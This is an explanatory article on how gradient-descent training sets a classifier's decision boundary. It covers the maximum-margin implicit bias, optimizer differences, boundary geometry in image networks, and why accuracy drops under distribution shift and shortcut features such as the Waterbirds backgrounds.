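# How training data set a classifier's decision boundary, and why its reliability changes between operating environments

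## What a classifier, a decision boundary and a gradient step are

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label an X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or a server's readings as healthy or faulty. Engineers collect examples whose class they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit those examples, so nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. The usual procedure, gradient descent, changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the data used for that step.

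The training examples therefore determine where the classifier switches from one answer to the other, and they always come from particular settings, such as certain hospitals, machines or seasons. A classifier that is nearly always right in the setting that supplied its examples can be wrong much of the time in another. The arithmetic behind this is simple enough to do by hand in two dimensions, and it applies approximately to large neural networks.

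### Score, boundary and margin

The simplest case is the linear classifier. An input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …), its features, which might be a temperature and an error rate. The classifier holds a list of weights w of the same length and computes a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. With two features it is a straight line, and the arrow w stands at right angles to it, pointing to the positive side. (A line of this kind always runs through the origin. Giving every input an extra feature equal to 1 lets it lie anywhere and changes nothing below.)

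The true label y is +1 or −1. The product y w·x, called the example's signed margin, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Dividing it by the length of w gives the signed distance from the boundary. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) defines a dataset as linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. The w of length 1 that makes the smallest margin as large as possible defines the maximum-margin boundary. Long training on separable data tends to approach this boundary.

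### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a number that measures how bad an answer is. The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability: it climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The probability that the classifier gives to the true label is s(y w·x), and the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln s(y w·x) = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

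The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of +3, 0.69 at zero and 3.05 at −3. A confident correct answer adds almost nothing to the total loss, but the loss from a mistake grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) contrasts this with fitting a line to the labels by least squares, where points far on the correct side of the boundary can dominate the fit.

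The gradient takes two lines. Let m stand for the margin y w·x. The derivative of ln(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to m is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which equals −s(−m). The margin itself changes with w at the rate y x. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is −s(−m) y x, and a step of size η against it gives the update:

w becomes w + η s(−y w·x) y x.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* reaches the same formula with labels 0 and 1, where the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, times x.

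The example and the step size fix everything in the update except the factor s(−y w·x). That factor is about 0.05 for an example with a margin of +3, 0.5 for one on the boundary and 0.95 for one with a margin of −3, so badly classified examples shift the weights most. A proof in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) relies on the fact that points with low loss contribute little to each update, so the remaining points decide its direction. Because s never exceeds 1, a single example cannot shift the weights by more than η times the length of its feature vector. An example with very large readings can still shift them a long way, which is one reason to put all features on a common scale before training.

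In practice, a step averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, typically 32 to 128. If the batch is drawn at random from the training set, its gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole set. This isn't true if the data are sorted. For example, astronomical catalogues may be sorted by sky position or observation time. Unless they are shuffled, each batch covers one patch of sky, and its gradient is biased toward that patch. The same bias occurs in any model that receives its data one environment at a time.

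### One step, worked through

A classifier with initial weights w = (1, 0) has the vertical axis as its boundary and counts everything to the right as positive. Suppose η = 1 and the training example is x = (1, 2) with label y = −1. Its score is 1, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive, and the margin is −1. The factor s(1) is about 0.731, so the update subtracts 0.731 × (1, 2) from w, and the new weights are about (0.27, −1.46).

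The example now scores −2.66 and is correct. Its loss has dropped from 1.31 to 0.07. But the boundary has swung through about 80 degrees, and other points have changed their scores too, although none of them took part in the step:

| Point | Inner product with (1, 2) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training example | 5 | 1 | −2.66 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1.19 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
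| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1.73 |

If (1, 1) belongs to the positive class, it was classified correctly before the step and incorrectly after it.

The second column explains the last. If w changes by η s(−y w·x) y x, then the score of any other point x′ changes by

η s(−y w·x) y (x·x′).

For a linear classifier, this expression is exact at any step size. If another point's features line up with those of the training example, its score moves in the same direction as the example's. If they are at right angles, its score doesn't change, and if the angle is more than a right angle, its score moves in the opposite direction. The change does harm when it shrinks the other point's margin, which changes by the same expression multiplied by that point's label y′. The margin therefore shrinks whenever y y′ (x·x′) is negative. For (1, 2) and (1, 1), with opposite labels, that quantity is −3.

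On some datasets, no gradient step lowers the margin of any training example, whatever the step size. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) considers inputs of length at most 1 that some boundary separates with a margin of at least 1/√2, about 0.71. If each input is multiplied by its label, the resulting vectors all lie within 45 degrees of one common direction. Any two of them are then at most 90 degrees apart, so y y′ (x·x′) is never negative and no step can lower a margin. This condition is demanding because the two classes must sit compactly on opposite sides of the origin. Where two classes resemble each other in most of their features, as (1, 2) and (1, 1) do, a correction for an example in one class lowers the margins of examples in the other.

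Training on both classes normally repairs the disturbance. If the next step uses (1, 1) with its positive label, the weights become about (1.04, −0.69). The positive point then scores 0.34 and the negative one −0.35, so both are classified correctly. This repair requires the positive point to appear in the data, so it doesn't happen in an environment that supplies only negative examples like (1, 2).

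### The same rule in a neural network

A neural network's score is a nonlinear function of thousands or billions of parameters. Near the current parameter values, the score can be treated as linear in the parameters, and the same rule then applies with x·x′ replaced by the inner product of two gradients. Each gradient lists how the score of one input responds to each parameter, and the inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this number is large when two inputs induce similar parameter gradients, so a step that changes the prediction on one tends to change the prediction on the other in a related way. The table of these numbers for all pairs of inputs is called the empirical neural tangent kernel.

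Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the rule for one step on one example and shows that its error is of order η², which is negligible when steps are small. He illustrates the rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a deliberately large step size to make the effect visible. After a single step on an image of a "4", the network also gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a "9". Its output for a "0" hardly changed. A "4" looks more like a "9" than like a "0", and the network's gradients for "4" and "9" are correspondingly more similar. The effect accumulates over many steps, then fades near the end of training, once the network has learned to tell the digits apart.

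However, training can also change the kernel, the network's measure of similarity. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) note in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* that the kernel stays almost constant only in very wide networks trained with very small steps. The formula is therefore reliable for one step or a few, but over a long run the gradients must be recomputed along the way.

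Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, tested how well gradients predict the effect of a whole second round of training. They trained a network on one task, used the gradients to predict how its outputs on that task would shift during training on the next, and then ran the second training to compare. They used two image benchmarks, which divide the MNIST digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs into successive tasks. On both, the predicted and actual shifts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical direction, though this measure ignores the size of the shifts. If the inner layers stay fixed and only a linear last layer trains, the prediction is algebraically exact, because the network is then a linear classifier on fixed features. When all layers train, the prediction is only a local approximation. The derivation also assumes squared error,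 and Hidekel and Raviv leave the extension to cross-entropy, the family that includes the logistic loss, as an open problem.

Training on one input would have no side effects on others only if the inner product were zero for every pair of different inputs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that in a language model with such a kernel, training on one problem would never degrade another, but that real kernels are not like this because all examples share the same parameters. Such a kernel would also make learning useless. Generalization comes from the same term in the formula as interference, so practice on one problem would never improve another.

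### Where the boundary goes

Training moves the boundary toward a misclassified example and, if the steps are large enough or numerous enough, past it. In the worked step, (1, 2) began on the wrong side, at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and ended on the right side at a distance of about 1.8. The boundary moves away from an example that is already correct, because each update turns w a little further toward y x, so it is imprecise to say, as people sometimes do, that training moves the boundary "toward the data". With many examples, the boundary stops, or nearly stops, where these pushes balance, and the push from any one example can be outweighed by the others.

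Training examples can't push the boundary in regions where there are none. A straight boundary still extends into those regions, but only because it is assumed to be straight, not because of any observation there. Zhao gives a short proof that no training method can avoid this problem. Suppose a region never appears in the training data but does appear in use, and two possible worlds have opposite true labels throughout that region and the same labels everywhere else. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any learner without further assumptions builds the same classifier in both, and in at least one of them that classifier performs badly on the region.

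A linear classifier is also most confident there. Its score grows in proportion to the input. With the starting weights of the worked example, it gives (1, 1) a 73 per cent probability of being positive and (10, 10) more than 99.99 per cent, even if no training example was near (10, 10).

### Environments and kinds of shift

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" for any condition that can change the characteristics of the data, such as a time, region, institution, measuring device or way of collecting records. Formally, each environment has its own joint probability distribution of inputs and labels. Two environments can differ in three basic ways.

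| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The probability of each label, given the input | The second hospital treats older patients |
| Label shift | How common each class is | What the inputs of each class look like | Pneumonia is rarer in the second hospital |
| Concept shift | The probability of each label, given the input | Nothing need stay the same | The same reading means something different on another scanner |

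Covariate shift is in principle the mildest kind of shift, because a boundary that was right everywhere is still right. Problems arise when the new inputs fall where the training data were sparse, or when the true boundary is curved and the classifier could only fit a straight one. Lin and colleagues note that the best linear approximation to a curved relationship can change with the inputs it is fitted to, even if the relationship itself stays the same.

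Label shift changes the log-odds of every input by the same amount. Suppose the score equals the true log-odds of the positive class in a training environment where half the cases are positive. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of a term that depends on what each class looks like and a term that depends on how common each class is. If positives fall to 5 per cent of cases, the first term stays the same and the second drops by ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. An input on the old boundary now has a 5 per cent chance of being positive, and the boundary with the fewest errors lies where the old score is about 2.94. Anyone who knows the new class frequencies can make this correction without retraining.

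Concept shift offers no such shortcut, and it can occur even when the underlying problem is the same. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a patient's true state of health determines the outcome by the same rule everywhere, but hospitals record that state differently. A classifier receives only the record, so the relation between its input and the outcome differs between hospitals. This is also why naming a shift is not enough. Zhao warns that calling something covariate shift is useful only if the relation between input and label has stayed the same, which somebody has to check.

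### Frozen and updated models

The effect of a shift on a classifier depends on whether training has stopped. A frozen model keeps the same parameters after training, so its boundary stays the same in every hospital and season. If its error rate rises, the cause is a change in the inputs it receives or in their correct labels. An updated model continues to take gradient steps while in use or as new data come in. Data from each environment then move the boundary by the rule worked out above, and the model can become worse in an earlier environment that has not changed (researchers call this forgetting).

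For a frozen model, it is enough to test the same parameters in each environment. An updated model also needs to be tested again in the old environments after it is trained on the new ones. In both cases, a shared model, which uses one set of parameters for several environments, may have to work in environments where the best boundaries differ.

### Measuring reliability

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers, computed separately for each environment. Pooling the environments can obscure poor accuracy in a small one. If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate in an environment with 90 per cent of the cases and 55 per cent accurate in another with the remaining 10 per cent, its pooled accuracy is 91 per cent. Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. In the supernova searches that *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* describes, the events of interest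 can make up less than 0.1 per cent of all objects, so a program that always answers "no" would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate without finding any of them.

AUC, short for area under the curve, avoids that problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two positive cases score 3 and 1 and two negative cases score 2 and −1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 5 to every score leaves the AUC at 0.75 but puts all four cases on the positive side of the boundary, and accuracy drops from 75 to 50 per cent. AUC therefore does not measure how well the boundary is placed. Under pure label shift it does not change, though accuracy at the old boundary may get much worse.

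Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent turn out positive. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the probability itself, and a shift easily disrupts it. In the label-shift example above, only 5 per cent of the cases assigned a probability of 50 per cent were positive. Zhao adds that averaging several separately trained networks often improves calibration under moderate shift, but severe shift can still produce confident errors.

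None of these measures shows how well a classifier works in an environment that is missing from the test data. Classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the collected examples, set aside before training. If all the examples come from one hospital, the test examples reflect the same patient population, scanners and record-keeping practices as the training examples, so a rule that works only at that hospital will pass the test.

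## One fixed dataset: which observations end up setting the boundary

With many training examples, the boundary stops where their pushes balance. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, however, the pushes never balance, because making a separating w longer always lowers the loss. Training could then go on forever, and the final boundary depends on the direction in which the weights grow. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w toward the direction that gives the maximum-margin boundary. This holds for every linearly separable dataset, any starting weights and any fixed step size below a certain limit. The loss contains no term that rewards a large margin, so this preference, called an implicit bias, comes from the training procedure itself.

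### Why only the nearest examples still count

A gradient step on the whole dataset adds up one term per example, s(−y w·x) y x. If a vector u separates the classes, its inner product with every term is positive, because u gives each example a positive margin and s is always positive. The terms therefore can't cancel, and no finite w has a zero gradient. Gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss still drives the gradient toward zero, so every factor s(−y w·x) must shrink to zero. This requires every margin, and therefore the length of w, to grow without bound.

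At large margins, s(−m) is almost exactly e^(−m). Suppose the direction of w settles, and let r be the length of w. An example at distance d from the boundary then has a margin of rd, so its pull on the weights is proportional to e^(−rd). Sutherland (2025) uses this in *Implicit Regularization and Margins* to compare two examples. The ratio of their pulls is e^(−r(d₁ − d₂)) multiplied by the ratio of the lengths of their feature vectors. If the feature vectors have equal length, an example at distance 2 pulls 37 per cent as hard as one at distance 1 when r is 1, 0.7 per cent as hard when r is 5, and less than 0.005 per cent as hard when r is 10. Giving the farther example a larger fixed weight in the loss only delays this decline.

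Eventually, nearly all the change in w comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. As w grows, the starting weights and early steps make up a vanishing share of it, so its direction approaches that of a sum of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient α.

That is enough to identify the boundary. If we scale the sum so that every support vector has a margin of exactly 1, and call the result ŵ, then ŵ·ŵ equals the sum of the coefficients. For any other weight vector v that gives every example a margin of at least 1, v·ŵ is at least that same sum. So v·ŵ ≥ ŵ·ŵ, which means v is at least as long as ŵ. When the smallest margin is 1, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is 1 divided by the length of the weights, so the shortest weights, ŵ, give the maximum-margin boundary. This argument assumes that the direction of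 the weights converges, which Soudry and colleagues prove in full.

### How slowly the boundary settles

The speed follows from the simplest possible case, a single positive example at x = 1 with one weight w. Late in training the weight grows at the rate e^(−w), so after t small steps it is about ln t, and the loss, e^(−w), is about 1/t. For a general separable dataset, Soudry and colleagues obtain

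w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss again falls like 1/t. The error in the direction is roughly the remainder divided by the growing first term, so it falls only like 1/ln t. To halve that error, training has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Over the same stretch the loss drops by a factor of a thousand. A tiny training loss is therefore poor evidence that the boundary has stopped moving, and so is a training error of zero.

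Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network, the standard type for images, trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The validation columns show results for images not used in training.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
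| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Soudry and colleagues read the last column as a sign that the margin was still improving after training error reached zero. But the improvement between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 is only two images in ten thousand, which is weak evidence. The rise in validation loss is much clearer, and the theory explains it. Once the direction of w is nearly fixed, further training mostly makes w longer and every score larger. The classifier then grows more confident in its wrong answer for any image on the wrong side of the boundary, and the loss on that image grows in proportion to ln t. Calibration gets worse even though the boundary stays the same or improves slightly. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

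### A threshold on one axis

Suppose each input is a single reading, x, and the training set has negative examples at 1 and 2 and positive examples at 6 and 8. The support vectors are 2 and 6, so the maximum-margin threshold is midway between them, at 4. With the extra constant feature that lets a boundary lie away from the origin, the limiting score is proportional to 0.5x − 2, which equals −1 at x = 2 and +1 at x = 6. The threshold approaches 4 slowly. With a step size of 0.05 and the loss summed over the four examples, the formula above gives a threshold of about 3.84 after 20,000 steps and about 3.92 after 20 million.

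(The midpoint is not automatic. Soudry and colleagues point out that the constant feature makes its own weight, the offset, part of the length that training keeps small. If the nearest negative were at −1 and the nearest positive at 5, the threshold would tend to 1, although the midpoint is 2. For the readings used here the two agree.)

Adding a positive example at 9 leaves the limit at 4, because the example lies 5 units from the threshold and the support vectors lie only 2 units away. After 20,000 steps, the new example's factor in the update would be below one ten-millionth. Another hundred positives at 9 would not move the limit either.

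By contrast, a positive example at 3 gets a score of about −2.7 after the same 20,000 steps, so its factor in the update is 0.94, more than 300 times that of any other example. It soon dominates training. The support vectors become 2 and 3, and the threshold moves to 2.5. Deleting the examples at 1, 6 and 8 would now leave the limit unchanged. The gap on each side of the threshold shrinks from 2 units to half a unit, so small errors in the readings matter more.

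A classifier trained only in the first environment would make errors in a second one where the negatives again lie at 1 and 2 but the positives begin at 3. It would label every reading between 3 and 4 as negative, and so miss a fifth of the positives if they occur evenly between 3 and 8. More data from the first environment would not help as long as the positives there start at 6. If training resumes, one labelled example at 3 is enough to correct the threshold.

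This sensitivity to single observations makes the threshold vulnerable to labeling errors. If someone mislabels a negative example at 3 as positive, the threshold moves just as far. The theorem stops applying once the classes overlap. A positive example at 1.5, between the two negatives, would give the loss a minimum at finite weights, and every example would then keep some influence on the threshold.

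### Other optimizers, other boundaries

The maximum-margin result applies to gradient descent and closely related methods. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) summarizes work showing that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch, reaches the same boundary under suitable conditions. Soudry and colleagues found in experiments that adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, made no qualitative difference. However, follow-up work found that training does not reach the maximum-margin boundary when the loss falls off much more slowly than an exponential, because distant examples then keep too much influence.

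Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for a general class of learning-rate schedules, Adam also leads to a maximum-margin linear classifier, but for a different definition of margin. Adam maximizes the smallest margin for a given size of the largest weight in w, rather than for a given ordinary length of w as gradient descent does.

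A dataset of two points shows how the optimizer determines where the boundary runs in the gap between the classes. The positive example is (3, 1) and the negative one is (−3, −1). Gradient descent tends to weights proportional to (3, 1), and Adam tends to weights proportional to (1, 1). Both classifiers label both training examples correctly, but for a new input at (−1, 2), the first gives a score of −1 and the second a score of +1.

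Later results show that this description of Adam holds only under some conditions. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example per step, ends at the same boundary as gradient descent. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied an idealized, continuous-time version of Adam on linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They found no single definition of margin that Adam maximizes in every run when the network has three or more layers and the learning rate is constant. The limit depends on the starting weights, so two runs of the same network on the same data could end at different boundaries, which can't happen in the limit for gradient descent on a linear classifier.

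### Whether the result carries over to neural networks

The theorem applies directly to a network's last layer if the inner layers stop changing and their outputs are linearly separable. The support vectors are then the examples whose inner-layer outputs lie nearest the boundary, which may not be the nearest ones in the original input space.

When all layers train, the guarantee is weaker. In many networks without offset terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the score by c^L, where L is the number of layers. For such networks, Sutherland describes the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the Lth power of the parameter vector's length. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent approximately increases this quantity and ends at a parameter direction that satisfies the first-order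 conditions for a maximum. Those conditions guarantee the best possible margin for a linear classifier but not for a network, and Sutherland notes that training sometimes fails to reach even a local maximum.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, found a setting in which a network does reach the best margin. Their network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones by a fixed factor, so the boundary can bend. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that every example x has a mirror image −x with the opposite label. Lyu and colleagues proved that training with infinitesimally small steps from small random weights still ends at a straight boundary, the maximum-margin one, and that no network of this kind has a larger normalized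 margin on such data. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the starting weights, or about 99.8 per cent for ten hidden units.

The explanation lies at the start of training, when the weights are tiny. Every score is then near zero, so every example has the same factor, one half. All hidden units turn toward or away from one direction, the average of the examples after each is multiplied by its label. From then on, the network behaves much like one with only two units, whose training Lyu and colleagues could follow to the maximum-margin boundary.

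A small change to the data can keep training from reaching the largest normalized margin the network could achieve. Lyu and colleagues start with any linearly separable dataset and add three positive examples. One is very far from the old maximum-margin boundary, straight out on the positive side. The other two are barely on the positive side, far out to the left and right. A bent boundary would now have a larger normalized margin than any straight one, but with high probability training still ends at a straight boundary.

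A distant positive had no effect on the limit in the threshold problem, but the very distant example matters here because of that early phase, when closeness to the boundary does not yet matter and an example with large features dominates the average direction. Knowing which examples lie nearest a network's boundary is therefore not enough to predict where the boundary will end up.

### Where image networks place their boundaries

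The proofs cover small or idealized networks. For larger ones, researchers measure the boundary directly by changing an input until the network's answer changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, did this separately for different directions in the input space. In one test, they trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples from a 100-dimensional dataset in which a single direction separated the classes and the other 99 held only random noise. The median distance from an example to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, and 102 within a random three-dimensional set of directions at right angles to it. The boundary was close to the data only in the direction that carried information about the label.

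Real photographs don't come with a list of informative directions, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and high frequencies its fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had boundaries close to the images along low frequencies and far away along high ones. To test whether this came from the network design, the team swapped low and high frequencies in every training image and trained again. The pattern of distances largely swapped too, though not exactly, so it must come mainly from the data.

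On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even across frequencies, which suggested that the network was also relying on fine detail. The team therefore made a copy of CIFAR-10 without the high frequencies. A network trained on this copy lost only about 3 per cent accuracy when tested on the original photographs, but a network trained on the originals classified only 27.45 per cent of the filtered images correctly. Filtering changes no labels, and it leaves enough information for about 90 per cent accuracy, as the network trained on the filtered images shows. The network trained on the originals had nearby boundaries in the high frequencies, and removing that detail moved many images across them.

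When the team trained that same network for a few more epochs on filtered images alone, its nearby boundaries in the high frequencies receded because the observations that had kept them in place were no longer part of training. An updated model can lose part of its boundary in this way.

Two further experiments tested how much the exact position of training examples matters. The first used an artificial dataset whose classes could be told apart along either of two directions. Along one, a straight boundary separated the classes with only a small gap, whose size the team varied. Along the other, the classes alternated in widely spaced bands. When the gap was very small, the network learned the alternating pattern. When the gap parameter passed about 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the straight boundary. Both solutions were 100 per cent accurate on test data, but they give different answers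 for inputs away from the training examples. A shift of a few tenths of a unit in the training data determined which solution the network learned.

The straight boundary also left less room than an alternating one could have. Neighbouring bands of opposite classes lay 10 units apart, so an alternating boundary could stay 5 units from all of them, ten times the straight boundary's distance at the switch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours solutions in which a straight path can connect examples of the same class without leaving their region, but they leave open whether other mechanisms could produce the same jump.

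The second experiment used a network with 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100 training images picked at random. The researchers moved each image just across the boundary, kept its old label and trained the network a little further. Near those images, the boundary shifted a long way in the same direction. It changed much less near 1,000 unmoved images, and overall accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. A few observations can therefore reshape the boundary locally, much as a few support vectors determine it in a linear classifier. But the influential examples in a network need not be the ones nearest the boundary, which makes them much harder to find.

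### Does training push the boundary away from the data?

The average distance between images and the decision boundary can shrink during training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training maximized it. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this distance after every epoch for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the average over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images rose sharply during the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was still declining late in training, when the error rates hardly changed. The distances for training and test images did not differ significantly.

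Mickisch and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training moves the boundary toward them until it passes them. Images that have just become correct therefore start out very near it. But correctly classified images in general also drew closer to the boundary, by more than the newly corrected ones can account for. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the distances shrank while the test error was still falling. Nor were the networks too small to keep larger distances, since the same designs kept much larger ones under adversarial training, in which half the images in each batch carry small changes chosen to mislead the network.

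This decline seems to conflict with the growing margins in the theory. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, cites measurements by Lyu and Li from 2020 in which normalized margins on MNIST and CIFAR kept growing during training. Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. The normalized margin compares the lowest training score with the size of the parameters. The distance in the input space is roughly the score divided by its slope, meaning how fast the score changes as the input changes. If the slope grows faster than the score, an image gets closer to the boundary even as its score rises. In a linear classifier the slope is the length of w, so the two quantities cannot diverge in this way. The theory also concerns only the worst training example after all examples are classified correctly, while Mickisch and colleagues averaged over all images,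 including misclassified ones.

These results need some caution. The method used, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image toward the nearest boundary of that approximation until the network's answer changes. The real boundary is no farther away than the distance found, but it could be closer. The datasets were also small, and the paper is marked as work in progress. It claims only that training does not move the boundary away from the data in every direction.

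In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly and searched for the shortest change to each image that altered the answer. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually remained close between these directions too. This counts against the idea that networks make such errors only in isolated pockets or at sharp spikes of the boundary.

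The training method affected these distances far more than the network's design or its test accuracy. For an ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions reduced accuracy to zero. (Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.) An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 65 per cent accuracy along the first direction and 84 to 87 per cent along the other nine. Its boundary was also flatter near the images, while the ordinarily trained network's boundary tended to bow away from them.

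Paiton and colleagues searched for the directions where the boundary was closest, so their distances describe a worst case. Ordinary noise is much less harmful because a random change has only a small component along any of those directions. The effect of a new environment on a frozen network therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. A large change does little harm along directions where the boundary is far away, but a small one can alter many answers if it affects features that the network learned to rely on, as the filter on the CIFAR-10 photographs did.

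## Birds and backgrounds: why training prefers a cue that holds only in some environments

Often more than one feature predicts the label, but some, called shortcuts, do so only in the environments where the training examples were collected. A shortcut lowers the training loss just as a dependable feature does, and training can give it most of the weight if it predicts the label more strongly or is easier to learn.

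The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95 per cent of each type of bird appear on the matching background, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95 per cent of the training images right.

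The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and tested it on new images from each group:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
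| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

The worst-group accuracy was 57.3 per cent, little better than guessing. Accuracy over the whole test set was 85.8 per cent, but mismatched backgrounds are far more common there than in the training set. The same four group accuracies average 97.0 per cent when weighted by the groups' proportions in the training set. An engineer who tested the network on a random part of the collected images would see roughly that figure and might not notice the poor accuracy on the worst group.

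Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it stopped improving. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but got only 60.0 per cent of new waterbirds on land right. It had apparently memorized the exceptions one by one. Kumar tested for this by blurring each training image and checking whether the network's answer changed. It changed for about 70 per cent of the images in the two small groups, but for only 7.3 and 3.5 per cent in the two large ones. Blurring removes the bird's fine detail and leaves the colours of the scenery, so a network that had properly learned to recognize these birds might have failed this test too. The gap between perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy is better evidence of memorization.

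### Two features, two environments

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem to two numbers per input, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature averages +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones in every environment. The shortcut averages +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones in one environment, where it agrees with the core feature, and the reverse in another. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1, so the shortcut is the better predictor where the two agree.

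For a feature with mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and variance 1, a reading z contributes 2μz to the log-odds of the positive class. In the agreeing environment, with equally common classes, the log-odds are therefore

4 × shortcut + 2 × core.

This score is linear, so logistic regression with enough data from that environment learns these weights, which give the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature. Halving the score doesn't move the boundary. For a positive case, the halved score 2 × shortcut + core has mean 5 and variance 5, so the classifier is correct with probability Φ(5/√5), or 98.7 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the disagreeing environment, the mean drops to −4 + 1 = −3 and the variance stays the same, so the probability falls to Φ(−3/√5), or 9.0 per cent.

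| Rule | Accuracy where the features agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut and core, 2 to 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Shortcut alone | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Core alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The combined rule is also confident when it is wrong. A typical positive case from the disagreeing environment has a shortcut of −2 and a core feature of 1. The rule gives this case log-odds of −6, or a 0.25 per cent chance of being positive.

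A few counterexamples in the training data help only a little. Suppose one case in twenty comes from the disagreeing environment, which is roughly the proportion of mismatched images in Waterbirds. The linear rule with the fewest errors overall then gives the core feature slightly more weight than the shortcut. This rule correctly classifies about 98 per cent of agreeing cases and 28 per cent of disagreeing ones.

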